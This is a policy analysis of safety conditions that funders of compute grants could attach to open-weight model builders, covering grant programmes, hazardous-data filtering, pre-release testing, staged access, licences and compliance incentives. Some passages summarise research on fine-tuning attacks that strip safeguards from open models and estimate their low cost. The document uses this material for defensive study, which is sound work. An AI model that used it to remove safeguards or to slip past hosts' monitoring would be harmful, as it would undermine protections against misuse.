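Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published its first open-weights model, Inkling, in July 2026. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's platform for training models further. The announcement suggests work on filters for hazardous training data, safeguards that survive later training, and measuring the marginal risk of a release. Applicants had until 25 September. The company's *Safety Research Grants* lists four selection criteria, starting with how directly a proposal addresses important problems in model safety. Recipients get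 up to six months of support with scheduled check-ins, which is closer supervision than Google or Nvidia describes.

This money could help funders who later want to set safety conditions, since they can't sensibly require a test that doesn't work. It places no duty on developers outside the programme.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) shows how much control a donor can ask for in exchange for a small award. Recipients don't have to publish, but if they do, they must use a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the work with credit, or another open licence that the company approves. If the work uses the company's materials or even mentions the company, recipients must also send the company a copy and wait for written approval. The terms set no deadline for the company's decision and do not limit its grounds for refusal.

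A recipient who publishes without approval could lose the remaining credits and face a court order stopping publication. Recipients agree in advance that a breach would cause the company "irreparable injury" and entitle it to equitable relief, which could include such an order. None of the public programmes' published terms go that far. The clause might prevent harm if, for example, a paper gave a working method for removing a model's safeguards. It would also let the company, which has the most to lose from a bad result about Inkling, block a paper that only showed those safeguards to be poor.

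A safety condition with an approval step could use the same mechanism, but it would need an independent reviewer and stated grounds for refusal. Thinking Machines Lab has also attached conditions to its model weights. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers anyone who uses the published weights or "any modified version", including people who never signed a grant agreement, whereas EuroHPC's military clause bound only the applicant.

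Philanthropic money for safety research often passes through an intermediary. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, finances its grants with $12 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* states that it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, for work on explaining the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any person. A safety condition for model builders would not suit a programme like this, because the recipients are not funded to release models.

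### The joint award to Ai2

The largest recent award to an American noncommercial builder combines public and private money. In August 2025, NSF agreed to contribute $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a five-year project led by Ai2 with four universities taking part. The models are meant to handle images and other data as well as text. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, noted that the award expanded Ai2's support beyond Paul Allen's estate, on which it had historically relied.

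The project has to produce open models because NSF is funding it to do so. The award abstract, NSF's *Research Infrastructure*, describes a suite of "powerful, well-documented, up-to-date, open models" with open-source interfaces, which Ai2 would like to offer to researchers at little or no cost in the long run. NSF's announcement calls the suite "fully open". Publishing weights without documentation would fall short of this plan.

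Ai2 would probably have published all this anyway. When it announced the award, Ai2 (2025) said it already released its models with data, code, evaluations and documentation. It often publishes exploratory work as well as the final model. *Open by design* (Ai2, 2026) estimates that such work can take up 82% of a training effort, and argues that publishing it spares other laboratories from repeating it. The openness condition is therefore very little burden for Ai2, much as the Apache licence was no burden for the Swiss team.

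The announcements and the abstract contain no safety duty, but they are not the contract. NSF made the award as a cooperative agreement, which means the agency takes a substantial part in the work as well as funding it. A second NSF record, *Governing Cooperative Agreement*, lists the parties, a nominal value of one dollar and the same dates as the main award, but none of the terms. Ai2 is probably also subject to the duties that apply to NSF recipients generally, because the call that led to the award, NSF's *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)*, refers applicants to the agency's general guide to proposals and awards. These documents do not show whether the agreement requires Ai2 to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The announcements also do not give the terms of Nvidia's share.

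How NSF pays matters more for a future safety condition than the wording of the announcements. NSF's award record shows $18.1 million of the $75 million formally committed, with about $57 million still to come and the project running until July 2030. NSF can therefore withhold money for years after the first models appear. Hosts of ordinary compute grants rarely have anything left to withhold, because a builder has often used its computing hours before it publishes. Nvidia may have less leverage than NSF, because a cluster built on its processors was already running for Ai2 by May 2026, and a donor can't easily take back machines in use.

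NSF's reasons for the award would make that power awkward to use. The agency presented OMAI as part of the White House AI Action Plan, under which the United States should produce the world's leading open models. Testing before release would be compatible with that aim, but a condition that led Ai2 to withhold a strong model would defeat it. NSF would then have to explain to the White House why a publicly funded model had not been released.

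### Ai2's other money

Ai2's core funding comes from a foundation, and the terms of that funding have changed while OMAI has been getting started. In March 2026 Ali Farhadi stepped down as chief executive. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that the cost of "extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that the board had to consider whether philanthropic money was best spent on keeping up with the big companies. He also said Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded. Farhadi then went to Microsoft with several colleagues, including Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who had co-led the OLMo language models.

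Ai2's main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Paul Allen's instructions. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing its overall annual funding with a process in which Ai2 proposes individual projects. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models. A spokesperson for the foundation replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the foundation was still developing its broader strategies. GeekWire later reported that the change to proposals had already happened.

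This change affects how much say the foundation has over each model. Under annual funding, one agreement covers everything the institute does, so a funder who dislikes one release can only cut the whole budget or leave it alone. Under a proposal process, the foundation can ask what each project will release and how the team will test it, and it can refuse one project without harming the others. The reporting covers what the foundation wants to fund but not the conditions it attaches, so it doesn't show whether the foundation asks these questions. If the foundation does prefer practical uses, any such questions would mostly concern tools for climate or health, while NSF and Nvidia pay for the general-purpose models.

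Google's latest gift to Ai2 is also for a practical use. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reported in November that Google is giving about $5 million in cash and $1.8 million in cloud credits for Ai2 to adapt NeuralGCM, a weather model Google developed, into an open-source model that projects the climate up to 50 years ahead. Ai2 plans to add the ocean to the model and release the training code. Bishop describes this as Ai2's plan, so the release may or may not be a condition of the gift. The credits are worth less to Ai2 than the same sum in cash because it can spend them only with Google, and they probably cost Google less than their face value.

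Ai2 still works on language models. Its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said in an interview published by Ai2 in May that open models "remain fundamental to what we do". On 30 November Ai2 announced Olmicro, a suite of five small models for studying how abilities develop during training. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the larger Apertus model. Ai2 is releasing the suite with intermediate versions, code and training logs. A funder would have little reason to demand elaborate tests for models this small, and the intermediate versions are useful to safety researchers.

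### Current AI

Current AI, a partnership founded at the Paris AI summit in 2025, could become a much bigger source of money for open models. It says it is mobilising $2.5 billion over five years to build a public alternative to proprietary AI. That would average $500 million a year, about 16 times the yearly average of the NSF and Nvidia award. However, "mobilising" is vague, and the $2.5 billion is a goal, not money already granted.

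Current AI's first product, an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat, runs on Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* reports that Current AI chose the model after an independent evaluation of open-weights models for the integrity of their provenance, openness, governance and multilingual ability. It does not list safety testing separately, though an evaluator might have considered it under governance. It also does not give the terms of Current AI's grants, so it is no evidence either way about safety conditions.

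Current AI selected a finished model and built a product on it, while EPFL stayed out of running the chatbot. Current AI's choice shows another way for a funder to influence builders. If a funder with a large budget announced that it would build only on models whose makers had published test results, builders who wanted the users and the attention would have a reason to run the tests, even if they had trained the model on someone else's machines. The funder could not stop a builder from publishing untested weights, because the weights are already public by the time it chooses a model.

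## Safety conditions that could be written into an award

A funder awarding computing time could attach five kinds of safety condition: a risk assessment at application, filtering of hazardous training data, testing before release against a stated threshold, staged or vetted access to the weights, and a licence that forbids listed uses. These conditions differ mainly in the effect they still have once the weights are public. Data filtering continues to limit the model's knowledge, while a licence restrains only people willing to obey it.

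### A risk assessment at application

The builder would add a page or two to its proposal describing the model's planned size, the sources of its training text, the subjects in which it might help someone do serious harm, and the release plan. The builder would also compare the expected model with models anyone can already download. Reviewers could raise questions about this document before they allocate any compute hours, and the funder could later check the finished model against it.

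An assessment helps most with projects whose danger comes from their subject rather than their size, such as protein language models, which learn patterns in the amino acid chains that make up proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained a series of these models with up to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. By the rule of thumb used for Apertus, training the largest took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Yet Maiwald and colleagues warn that such models could help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually publish the weights. A funder who screened applications by computing time alone would miss these projects.

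The weakness of the assessment is that the builder has to predict what a model will be able to do. Researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data lead to particular abilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Reviewers may also disagree. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two expert reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and found little cause for alarm, while the RAND Corporation looked at general language models and warned that they were approaching expert performance in biology. Reviewers who had each read a different one of these reports might ask a builder for quite different precautions.

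Applicants who want compute time have a reason to understate their model's risks. A funder should therefore use an applicant's risk assessment to decide which other conditions to attach to the award, not as evidence that the model will be safe.

### Filtering hazardous training data

An award could require the builder to filter text on a hazardous subject out of the training data. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove safeguards added after training, but if the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it. The builder would give the funder the filter's code, figures for how much text it removed, and test results for the finished model. This condition suits harms that depend on precise technical knowledge, such as making biological weapons.

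The main evidence that this protection can last after release comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full text and the others on versions without the documents that their filter had flagged as related to biological weapons.

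The filter had two stages. First, the researchers used a language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any training document with fewer than two of those terms was kept without further checks, which covered about 92% of the main training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then screened the rest. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main set, because they preferred losing harmless biology text to letting hazardous text through.

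Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 2,900 GPU hours, which was less than 1% of the computing used to train a model. A funder could add enough GPU hours to the award to cover filtering, so a builder could hardly refuse because of the computing it requires.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on it than the unfiltered one, and they scored about as well as random guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

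The researchers then attacked the models as a hostile user might, by training them further on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 adjustments of the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best protections added after the original training. The researchers also tried further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, as an innocent user might. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

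O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user supplies, for example by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. Filtering also seems to do little against harms that need no special knowledge, such as abusive language or a willingness to help with crimes. The models handled only text, had no training as chat assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. Multiple-choice scores also do not directly measure the ability to make a weapon.

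Even 10,000 steps would not much hinder someone with the right data, since four such attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers think the data may be harder to get, because WMDP's makers spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material could take more expertise to assemble. They leave open how much this would hinder an attacker.

The study is also an example of research that compute grants can support. CoreWeave donated the processors EleutherAI used to develop the filter, and the attacks ran on Isambard, a British academic computing cluster.

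### What the 2026 studies add

Document filters discard a lot of useful text because a single hazardous paragraph can cause a whole article to be removed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but they did about as well as unfiltered models in other sciences and the humanities, and slightly worse in biology.

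Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model ignorant of a subject could recognise it well enough to refuse. After they trained the models to decline medical questions, the token-removal model declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A builder who meets a filtering condition in the cheapest way could therefore end up with a less useful assistant.

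The study of protein models gives less reason to expect filtering to last. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, removed virus proteins from the training data. This reduced performance on viruses, especially in larger models, and had almost no effect on other proteins. But further training on the missing proteins restored the performance for less than $80 of processor time, even in the largest model. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so these models would lack the protection that O'Brien and colleagues hoped a shortage of data might provide.

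Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or to the hazardous data may also be necessary. They trained one run per model and used a single design, so the exact figures could differ elsewhere. Still, a funder should expect a filter to stop a casual user from getting help and to make a determined one find data and learn to train a model, but not to hold back a competent laboratory.

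The team followed its own conclusion and withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code, but published a paper describing the method. It had used Isambard-AI, a supercomputer within Britain's public AI research resource. A team in the same position would need an exception to NAIRR's openness rule.

### How to word a filtering condition

A condition that required only "filtering of harmful content" would be too easy to meet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and left detection of individual harms for the future. This filtering is sensible, but it does not address biological weapons. The award would have to specify the subject to be filtered, such as methods for making viruses more transmissible, and the test for whether the filter worked.

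Filtering appears to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) question whether a filter can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two draw on much the same knowledge. They also say that filtering across many languages is difficult. That would be a serious problem for a model as multilingual as Apertus, because an English word list would miss a hazardous passage in Hindi or Finnish.

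A funder can check compliance more easily with a fully open builder than with most companies. Developers who mention safety filtering tend to say little about what they removed, and cryptographic methods that could prove what went into a training run are still far too expensive for large models, as Casper and colleagues explain. If a builder publishes its training data, anyone, including the funder, can search it for hazardous text. Publishing the list of removed documents is riskier because an attacker could use it to find hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues kept their removed data private, and a funder could likewise ask to inspect a builder's removed data without requiring publication.

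### Testing before release against a stated threshold

Under this condition, the builder runs agreed tests on the finished model and may publish the weights only if the results fall below a level both sides set in advance. The funder receives the scores, the methods and enough detail to repeat the tests. Setting the level in advance means the builder does not have to decide what counts as dangerous when it most wants to publish, a judgement the Apertus team had to make itself.

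Someone will retrain an open-weight model, so the developer should retrain it first and test the altered version as well as the original. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 and found such a test for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Six reports mentioned safety work on the data, some in only a sentence or two. Developers may have run tests without reporting them, but a funder could not learn that from the reports.

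Even a careful builder can test only some of the ways others might alter its model. They can train it further, merge it with another model, delete some of its parameters or manipulate its internal calculations. Results also depend on small choices such as the size of each training step, and a defence that survives one attack can fail against another. Casper and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know which attacks a thorough test must include and which are redundant, and that no existing set of tests covers them all. A good result therefore shows only that the attacks tried did not work, although a bad result is good evidence of danger.

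The threshold is hard to set. Random guessing on a four-option test should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scored 46%. They had to drop the questions that other language models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. A contract that set a percentage on WMDP-Bio without specifying the version could lead to a dispute. Setting a threshold is even harder for protein models, because Maiwald and colleagues know of no benchmark that translates a model's performance into biological risk.

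A relative threshold would avoid part of this difficulty, because nobody would have to decide what score makes a model dangerous. The award could require that, after the same retraining, the model not do clearly better on the hazardous subject than the best model already available for download. The funder would still have to name the tests, the comparison model and the date on which to choose it.

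### Staged or vetted access to the weights

A model that fails its safety test could still be released in a limited way. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a tiered approach in which developers open a model only as far as they can show it to be safe. Most models would remain freely available. If a powerful model crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could let only approved researchers download the weights. Özcan and colleagues compare this with dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which give vetted scientists access to sensitive genetic and medical data.

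A more cautious option is a sandbox, where researchers use the model on somebody else's machines and never receive the weights. Özcan and colleagues want developers to withhold any model that would be unsafe even in a sandbox. They do not number the tiers or quantify the thresholds, and look mainly to national AI safety institutes to work those out.

A funder could turn this outline into a term of an award. The parties would agree on a default, such as full release under an open licence, and on the test results that would move the model to vetted download or to a sandbox. They would also agree on who decides and how soon, so that the funder could not delay publication indefinitely by failing to respond. The builder would give the funder the access rules and a record of who had been given access. The sandbox is quite practical for a public funder, because supercomputing centres already control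 who uses their machines. A centre that hosted the training could also host the finished model.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that controlled access needs continued funding, monitoring and infrastructure. A university team may have none of these once its grant ends. A funder who requires controlled access should therefore pay for it, or in practice nobody will be able to use the model.

The condition could prevent misuse by strangers and allow time to find problems before full release. It fails when one approved user copies the weights to a public website. A sandbox avoids that danger but also prevents some of the research that people want open weights for. Casper and colleagues discuss technical compromises, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's server or running an encrypted version. Splitting the model slows it down and may let attackers reconstruct the hidden part.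 The encryption methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the larger Apertus model.

A builder could also train a model so that it can be offered in two tiers. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of the model. The builder can then remove that part from the version for general release and keep the full model for trusted users. This would suit a funder who wants vaccine researchers to have the full model, though the results reported so far cover only language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

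### A licence that forbids listed uses

The fifth condition is that the builder publishes the weights under a licence that bans certain uses, such as weapons development or surveillance, and the funder approves the wording. This is the least burdensome condition because it uses no GPU hours and causes no delay. A law-abiding company will usually comply, so the licence can reduce careless or commercially motivated misuse, but the model will no longer be open source.

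A licence that restricts use does little to stop the people the other conditions are aimed at. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama for military purposes. They conclude that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. A builder with no legal department would find it harder than Meta to pursue a violation, especially in another country.

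The builder also has to discover the violation. A hidden mark in the weights might identify the model, but Casper and colleagues report that common alterations can make current watermarks for a model's output undetectable. Researchers can also compare two models to see whether one descends from the other, but doing so for everything on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, would take millions of comparisons.

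A badly drafted licence can reduce safety. Some large developers' terms create legal obstacles for researchers who test models in good faith, as Casper and colleagues complain. If a funder asks for a licence that restricts use, it should also ask that the licence expressly permit people to test the model and publish the faults they find.

### When stronger weights are already available

Any of these conditions can reduce only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. Suppose a university withholds a model because it could provide dangerous information about viruses, while anyone can download a stronger model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. A person who wants help with a weapon will use the stronger model, so withholding the university's model will prevent very little. Filters have the same limitation, because an attacker can choose another model.

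Casper and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, though the measurements they cite date from 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that open models gain hazardous abilities "a few months" after frontier systems do. Both estimates are for the leading open models, which come mostly from large companies, not for noncommercial ones. The noncommercial model Apertus trails those leading models, so its marginal risk is lower than a gap of 6 to 12 months would suggest.

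A funder would gain little by restricting the release of an ordinary language model. A short assessment and a small set of tests would be enough to confirm that the model is unexceptional. Stricter conditions make sense where no strong open model exists, as in some branches of biology or in languages that other models handle badly, and for public projects that aim to build frontier models.

The drawback of comparing a model with others is that the threshold rises whenever a company publishes something stronger, even something it never tested. Özcan and colleagues recall that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 for a possible role in weapons development. By July, DeepSeek's downloadable R1 was outscoring it on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may or may not have been as dangerous. A funder who uses a relative threshold should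 therefore compare the models on the hazardous subject itself and not assume that a higher general score means greater danger.

### An example: 10 million GPU hours

Suppose a public programme awards a university consortium 10 million GPU hours for a language model with 70 billion parameters. That is half of the Swiss AI Initiative's yearly budget and would last a little over 100 days at the peak rate of the Apertus run. Suppose also that testing takes 1% of the award, or 100,000 GPU hours. The 1% is illustrative and doesn't come from any programme.

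In its application, the consortium names the hazardous subjects, describes its filter, and proposes the tests, the threshold and the default form of release. The funder puts the 100,000 testing hours in a separate account, because a team that is behind schedule would otherwise be tempted to spend them on training. An institution, rather than an individual researcher, signs the agreement.

The consortium then filters its text. Applying the method from *Deep Ignorance* to 15 trillion tokens, as many as Apertus used, would take about 79,000 GPU hours if the compute needed rises in proportion to the amount of text. Before starting the main run, the consortium could also train two small models like those in the study, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. By the earlier rule of thumb, they would need about 0.7% of the operations of the main run, or about 72,000 GPU hours if the main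 run used the whole award. This trial would show whether the filter works while correcting it would still take little compute. Casper and colleagues warn that a builder may otherwise discover a bad filter only at the end of a long run and have to start again.

Halfway through, after about 5 million GPU hours, the consortium tests a saved intermediate version and sends the funder a short report. The funder releases the remaining hours once it has the report. If the model already shows far more knowledge of a hazardous subject than the trial suggested, the consortium can pause and look for the text that got past the filter. Stopping at this point saves the half of the award that would be used up if the model were tested only at the end.

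Before release, the consortium retrains copies of the model on hazardous text and measures what they have learned. The four attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 GPU hours for a model a tenth of this size. If GPU time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a similar round would take about 340 hours, and the testing account could cover nearly 300 rounds. Larger models are less convenient to train, but even if each round took ten times as many hours, the account would cover almost 30. GPU time is therefore unlikely to limit the tests. The consortium will have more trouble finding suitable text for the attacks and biologists who can judge the results.

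| Stage | Builder's duty | What the funder receives | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Name the hazards, filter, tests, threshold and default release | Risk assessment and signed plan | None |
| Before the main run | Filter the text; train a small pair of models | Filter code, removal figures, comparison of the pair | About 151,000 |
| Mid-training | Test an intermediate version | Short report before the second half of the award | Part of the 100,000 |
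| Before release | Retrain copies on hazardous text and test them | Scores, methods and proposed form of release | Rest of the 100,000 |
| After release | Publish results, report misuse, correct later versions | Incident reports from a named contact | None from the award |

Filtering, the trial and the tests together take about 251,000 GPU hours, or 2.5% of the award. A funder could grant these hours on top of the 10 million, so that the consortium would not have to train a smaller model to free up compute for the safety work.

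If the results stay below the threshold, the consortium publishes the weights under its open licence. Otherwise, the agreement gives it a fixed period to repair the model and test it again. If the model still fails, the public gets less than it paid for, but the host centre offers the model to approved researchers in a sandbox, and the consortium publishes its paper, code and the harmless part of its data.

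After release, the consortium could still take down its own copy of the model, warn users and correct the next version. The award could require it to do so and to keep a named contact for, say, two years. To enforce these requirements, the funder would then have to rely on the consortium's wish for another award.

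## Whether builders would accept the conditions and keep them

Before training starts, a builder decides whether to accept a funding condition, while the funder still controls all the computing time. Once the model is finished, the builder decides whether to do what it promised, and by then it has used most or all of that time. The funder may have a great deal of leverage at signing but very little at release, so acceptance and compliance need separate tests.

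### What a builder would sign

Suppose an award is worth A to a builder, meeting its condition costs C, and the builder's best alternative is worth B. The builder does at least as well by signing if C is no more than A − B.

Here is an example with invented figures. A public programme offers a university 2 million GPU hours with a safety condition attached. At $2 an hour, the award is worth $4 million. Another programme offers 1.2 million hours, worth $2.4 million, with no safety condition. The university will accept the larger award if meeting the condition costs at most $1.6 million, the difference between the two, and otherwise is better off with the smaller one.

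The price of $2 an hour comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report on the models of that name, which values 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 processors at $2.75 million. Renting by the hour can cost far more. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) gives a price of $6.98 an hour for one H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Some academic users pay almost nothing. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) lists a University of Zurich rate of 0.081 Swiss francs an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia processor, for which Amazon charges $3.43 and Microsoft $3.67. A group that lost such a rate would need more than thirty times the budget to buy the same hours commercially, so its outside option, the computing it could actually pay for, may be close to nothing.

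An alternative programme is also worth less than its advertised award, because the applicant may not win. In the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge, about 4% of the proposals that The Next Web counted won. If the university in the example had a one-in-four chance of getting the 1.2 million hours, B would fall to $0.6 million, and the university would accept a condition costing up to $3.4 million.

Filtering and testing would probably cost much less than any of these limits. In the 10-million-hour example, filtering, a trial run and testing took 2.5% of the hours. The same share of 2 million hours is 50,000 hours, or $100,000. Staff time and delay would add to that, but few builders would turn down $4 million because of these requirements.

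### What a builder would do at release

By the time of release, the builder has already used the computing time, so the value of the award no longer affects whether it complies. Its choice depends on what it could still lose. It has a financial reason to comply if complying costs at most p × (H + F), where p is the chance that the funder both detects a breach and punishes it, H is the support the funder is still holding back, and F is the present value of the future awards at stake.

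Suppose the funder in the example has kept back a tenth of the award, so H is $0.4 million. A breach would also cost the university its next $4 million award. The university would fall back on its outside option again, so it would lose only the difference of $1.6 million. Discounting that loss by 10%, because it is in the future, gives an F of $1.44 million. If p is 0.8, the university will bear a cost of up to about $1.47 million to comply. If it expects no further award, F is zero and the limit drops to $0.32 million.

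A condition costing $1.5 million would therefore pass the acceptance test and fail the compliance test. A signature is poor evidence that a builder will comply, especially since a builder who already means to break a condition doesn't count its full cost and so will sign more readily than an honest one.

The gap between accepting a condition and keeping it is widest for release restrictions. Suppose the finished model has a one-in-ten chance of failing its safety test, and withholding it would cost the builder $6 million in lost recognition and opportunities. At signing, the expected cost is only $0.6 million, so the builder accepts. If the model then fails, withholding it would cost the full $6 million, about four times the most the builder would give up to avoid the threatened penalties.

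The funder can narrow this gap by reducing what the builder loses by complying. It could allow time to repair the model, let approved researchers use it in a sandbox, and leave the builder free to publish the paper and code. These measures would all preserve part of the builder's reward. If they cut the cost of withholding the weights to $1.2 million, the builder in the example has a reason to comply. A duty to run tests and report the results is easier still to enforce, because the computing costs $100,000, which is below even the $0.32 million limit.

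These calculations leave out conscience and habit. Many researchers keep agreements because they gave their word, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld their protein models because of their own findings about risk. The compliance test shows how far a funder can rely on a builder without such scruples.

### How a pledge compares

A developer that breaks a pledge risks only its reputation, because it has no held-back support or future award to lose. To give the university the same reason to comply, with the same 80% chance of exposure and punishment, the damage to its reputation would have to cost it $1.84 million. A company with nervous business customers might lose that much. But a university group has no paying customers, and its colleagues may think better of it for publishing a model than for holding one back.

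Developers also have less reason to sign a pledge, because signing gets them nothing they would otherwise go without. This may help explain why so few noncommercial developers have signed one.

Breaking a grant agreement also looks bad, so a funding condition adds to the reputational risk rather than replacing it. But a grant condition covers only the funded project, while a pledge can cover everything a developer does, however it pays for the work. A builder can fully comply with a grant condition and still train an untested model on other machines.

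### How a funder can raise the stakes

Paying in stages increases H. The EU already does this with cash grants from Horizon Europe, its research programme. Under the model grant agreement, last revised in June, interim payments stop at 90% of the maximum grant, and the rest follows within 90 days of the final report (European Commission, 2026). The Commission can audit a project for up to two years after that, and the agreement has provisions for reducing a grant and recovering money. A funder that gives cash can therefore sometimes threaten to take back money it has already paid, as well as withhold the rest.

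A computing centre cannot take back used hours, and unused hours are of little use to a team that has finished its model. The last stage should therefore include something the builder will want after release, such as hours for the next version, machines on which the public can try the model, or salaries. A builder may need its host most just before release. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and their partners, reports that the centre temporarily moved extra machines to the Apertus project so that it could meet release deadlines. A funder could make such help depend on the test results.

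Public funders are familiar with funding AI projects in stages. SPRIND, the German innovation agency, announces in *THE VISION* (2026) that it will give new AI laboratories €125 million in three stages over 24 months. But holding back more of an award makes it worth less to the builder at signing. If a funder keeps a quarter of the computing time until after release, for example, the builder must train a smaller model or wait longer.

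Requiring the funder's approval before the last stage increases p, because the builder has to show its test results to be paid and the funder does not have to look for a breach. Approval is still only a contractual barrier, since a team with access to its own weights can publish them whatever the funder decides. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes, which the Swiss centre's external connection could in theory transfer in three seconds.

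After a model is published, the funder can punish the builder but cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. The threat of punishment can still deter the builder from breaking the conditions beforehand, and carrying it out can deter other builders.

Excluding a builder from later calls increases F if the builder plans to apply again. According to LUMI, EuroHPC's regular awards last one year, the 2026 cut-off dates were in March and September, and computing starts up to four months after a cut-off. Missing one cut-off could therefore delay a group by five months. A doctoral student who is about to leave has much less to lose, which is a reason to have the institution sign.

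Funders can help one another by honouring each other's exclusions, so that a builder who breaks one agreement loses more. They can also adopt the same condition, which lowers B in the acceptance test because a builder can no longer escape the condition by choosing another programme. If both public programmes in the example adopted the same condition, leaving a donor's 400,000 hours, worth $0.8 million, as the university's alternative, the university would accept a condition costing up to $3.2 million, and F would rise to $2.88 million. Shared tests would also lower the cost of complying, because a builder with awards from several programmes would need to run them only once.

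The table shows how the compliance limit changes from the original example, using invented figures throughout.

| Arrangement | p | H | F | Most the builder will bear at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.8 | $0.4 million | $1.44 million | $1.47 million |
| No future award | 0.8 | $0.4 million | None | $0.32 million |
| Breach hard to detect | 0.3 | $0.4 million | $1.44 million | $0.55 million |
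| A quarter of the award held back | 0.8 | $1 million | $1.44 million | $1.95 million |
| Programmes share rules and exclusions | 0.8 | $0.4 million | $2.88 million | $2.62 million |

### What a host can see of a training run

The value of p depends partly on what the computing centre can observe. Coles and colleagues combined hardware readings with progress reports from the training software. A centre that does this knows how many processors a job uses, how fast it processes the text and when it crashes. It would also notice if a builder never ran the jobs that testing hours were reserved for.

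Those readings don't show what the text contains. The Apertus team wrote the scripts that launched the training and brought its own software in containers, which are sealed packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. The centre kept the machines running but didn't choose what ran on them. If a team skipped its data filter, the processors would behave much as before.

The centre does hold the training data, though. The Apertus text was stored there as tokens, in some 2,800 files totalling about 63 terabytes. An inspector could use the project's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to turn the tokens back into text and then search it for hazardous passages. The agreement would have to permit the search, and someone would have to know what to look for.

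A host can miss even conspicuous activity. During the Apertus project, users downloaded files from a huge number of websites, partly to check whether the sites' owners had opted out of AI training. The centre learned of this from outside internet providers, who were alarmed because the traffic resembled an attempt to overload their networks. It has since changed its procedures and monitoring. Still, a centre that needed outsiders to tell it about traffic on that scale would probably not notice a missing filter.

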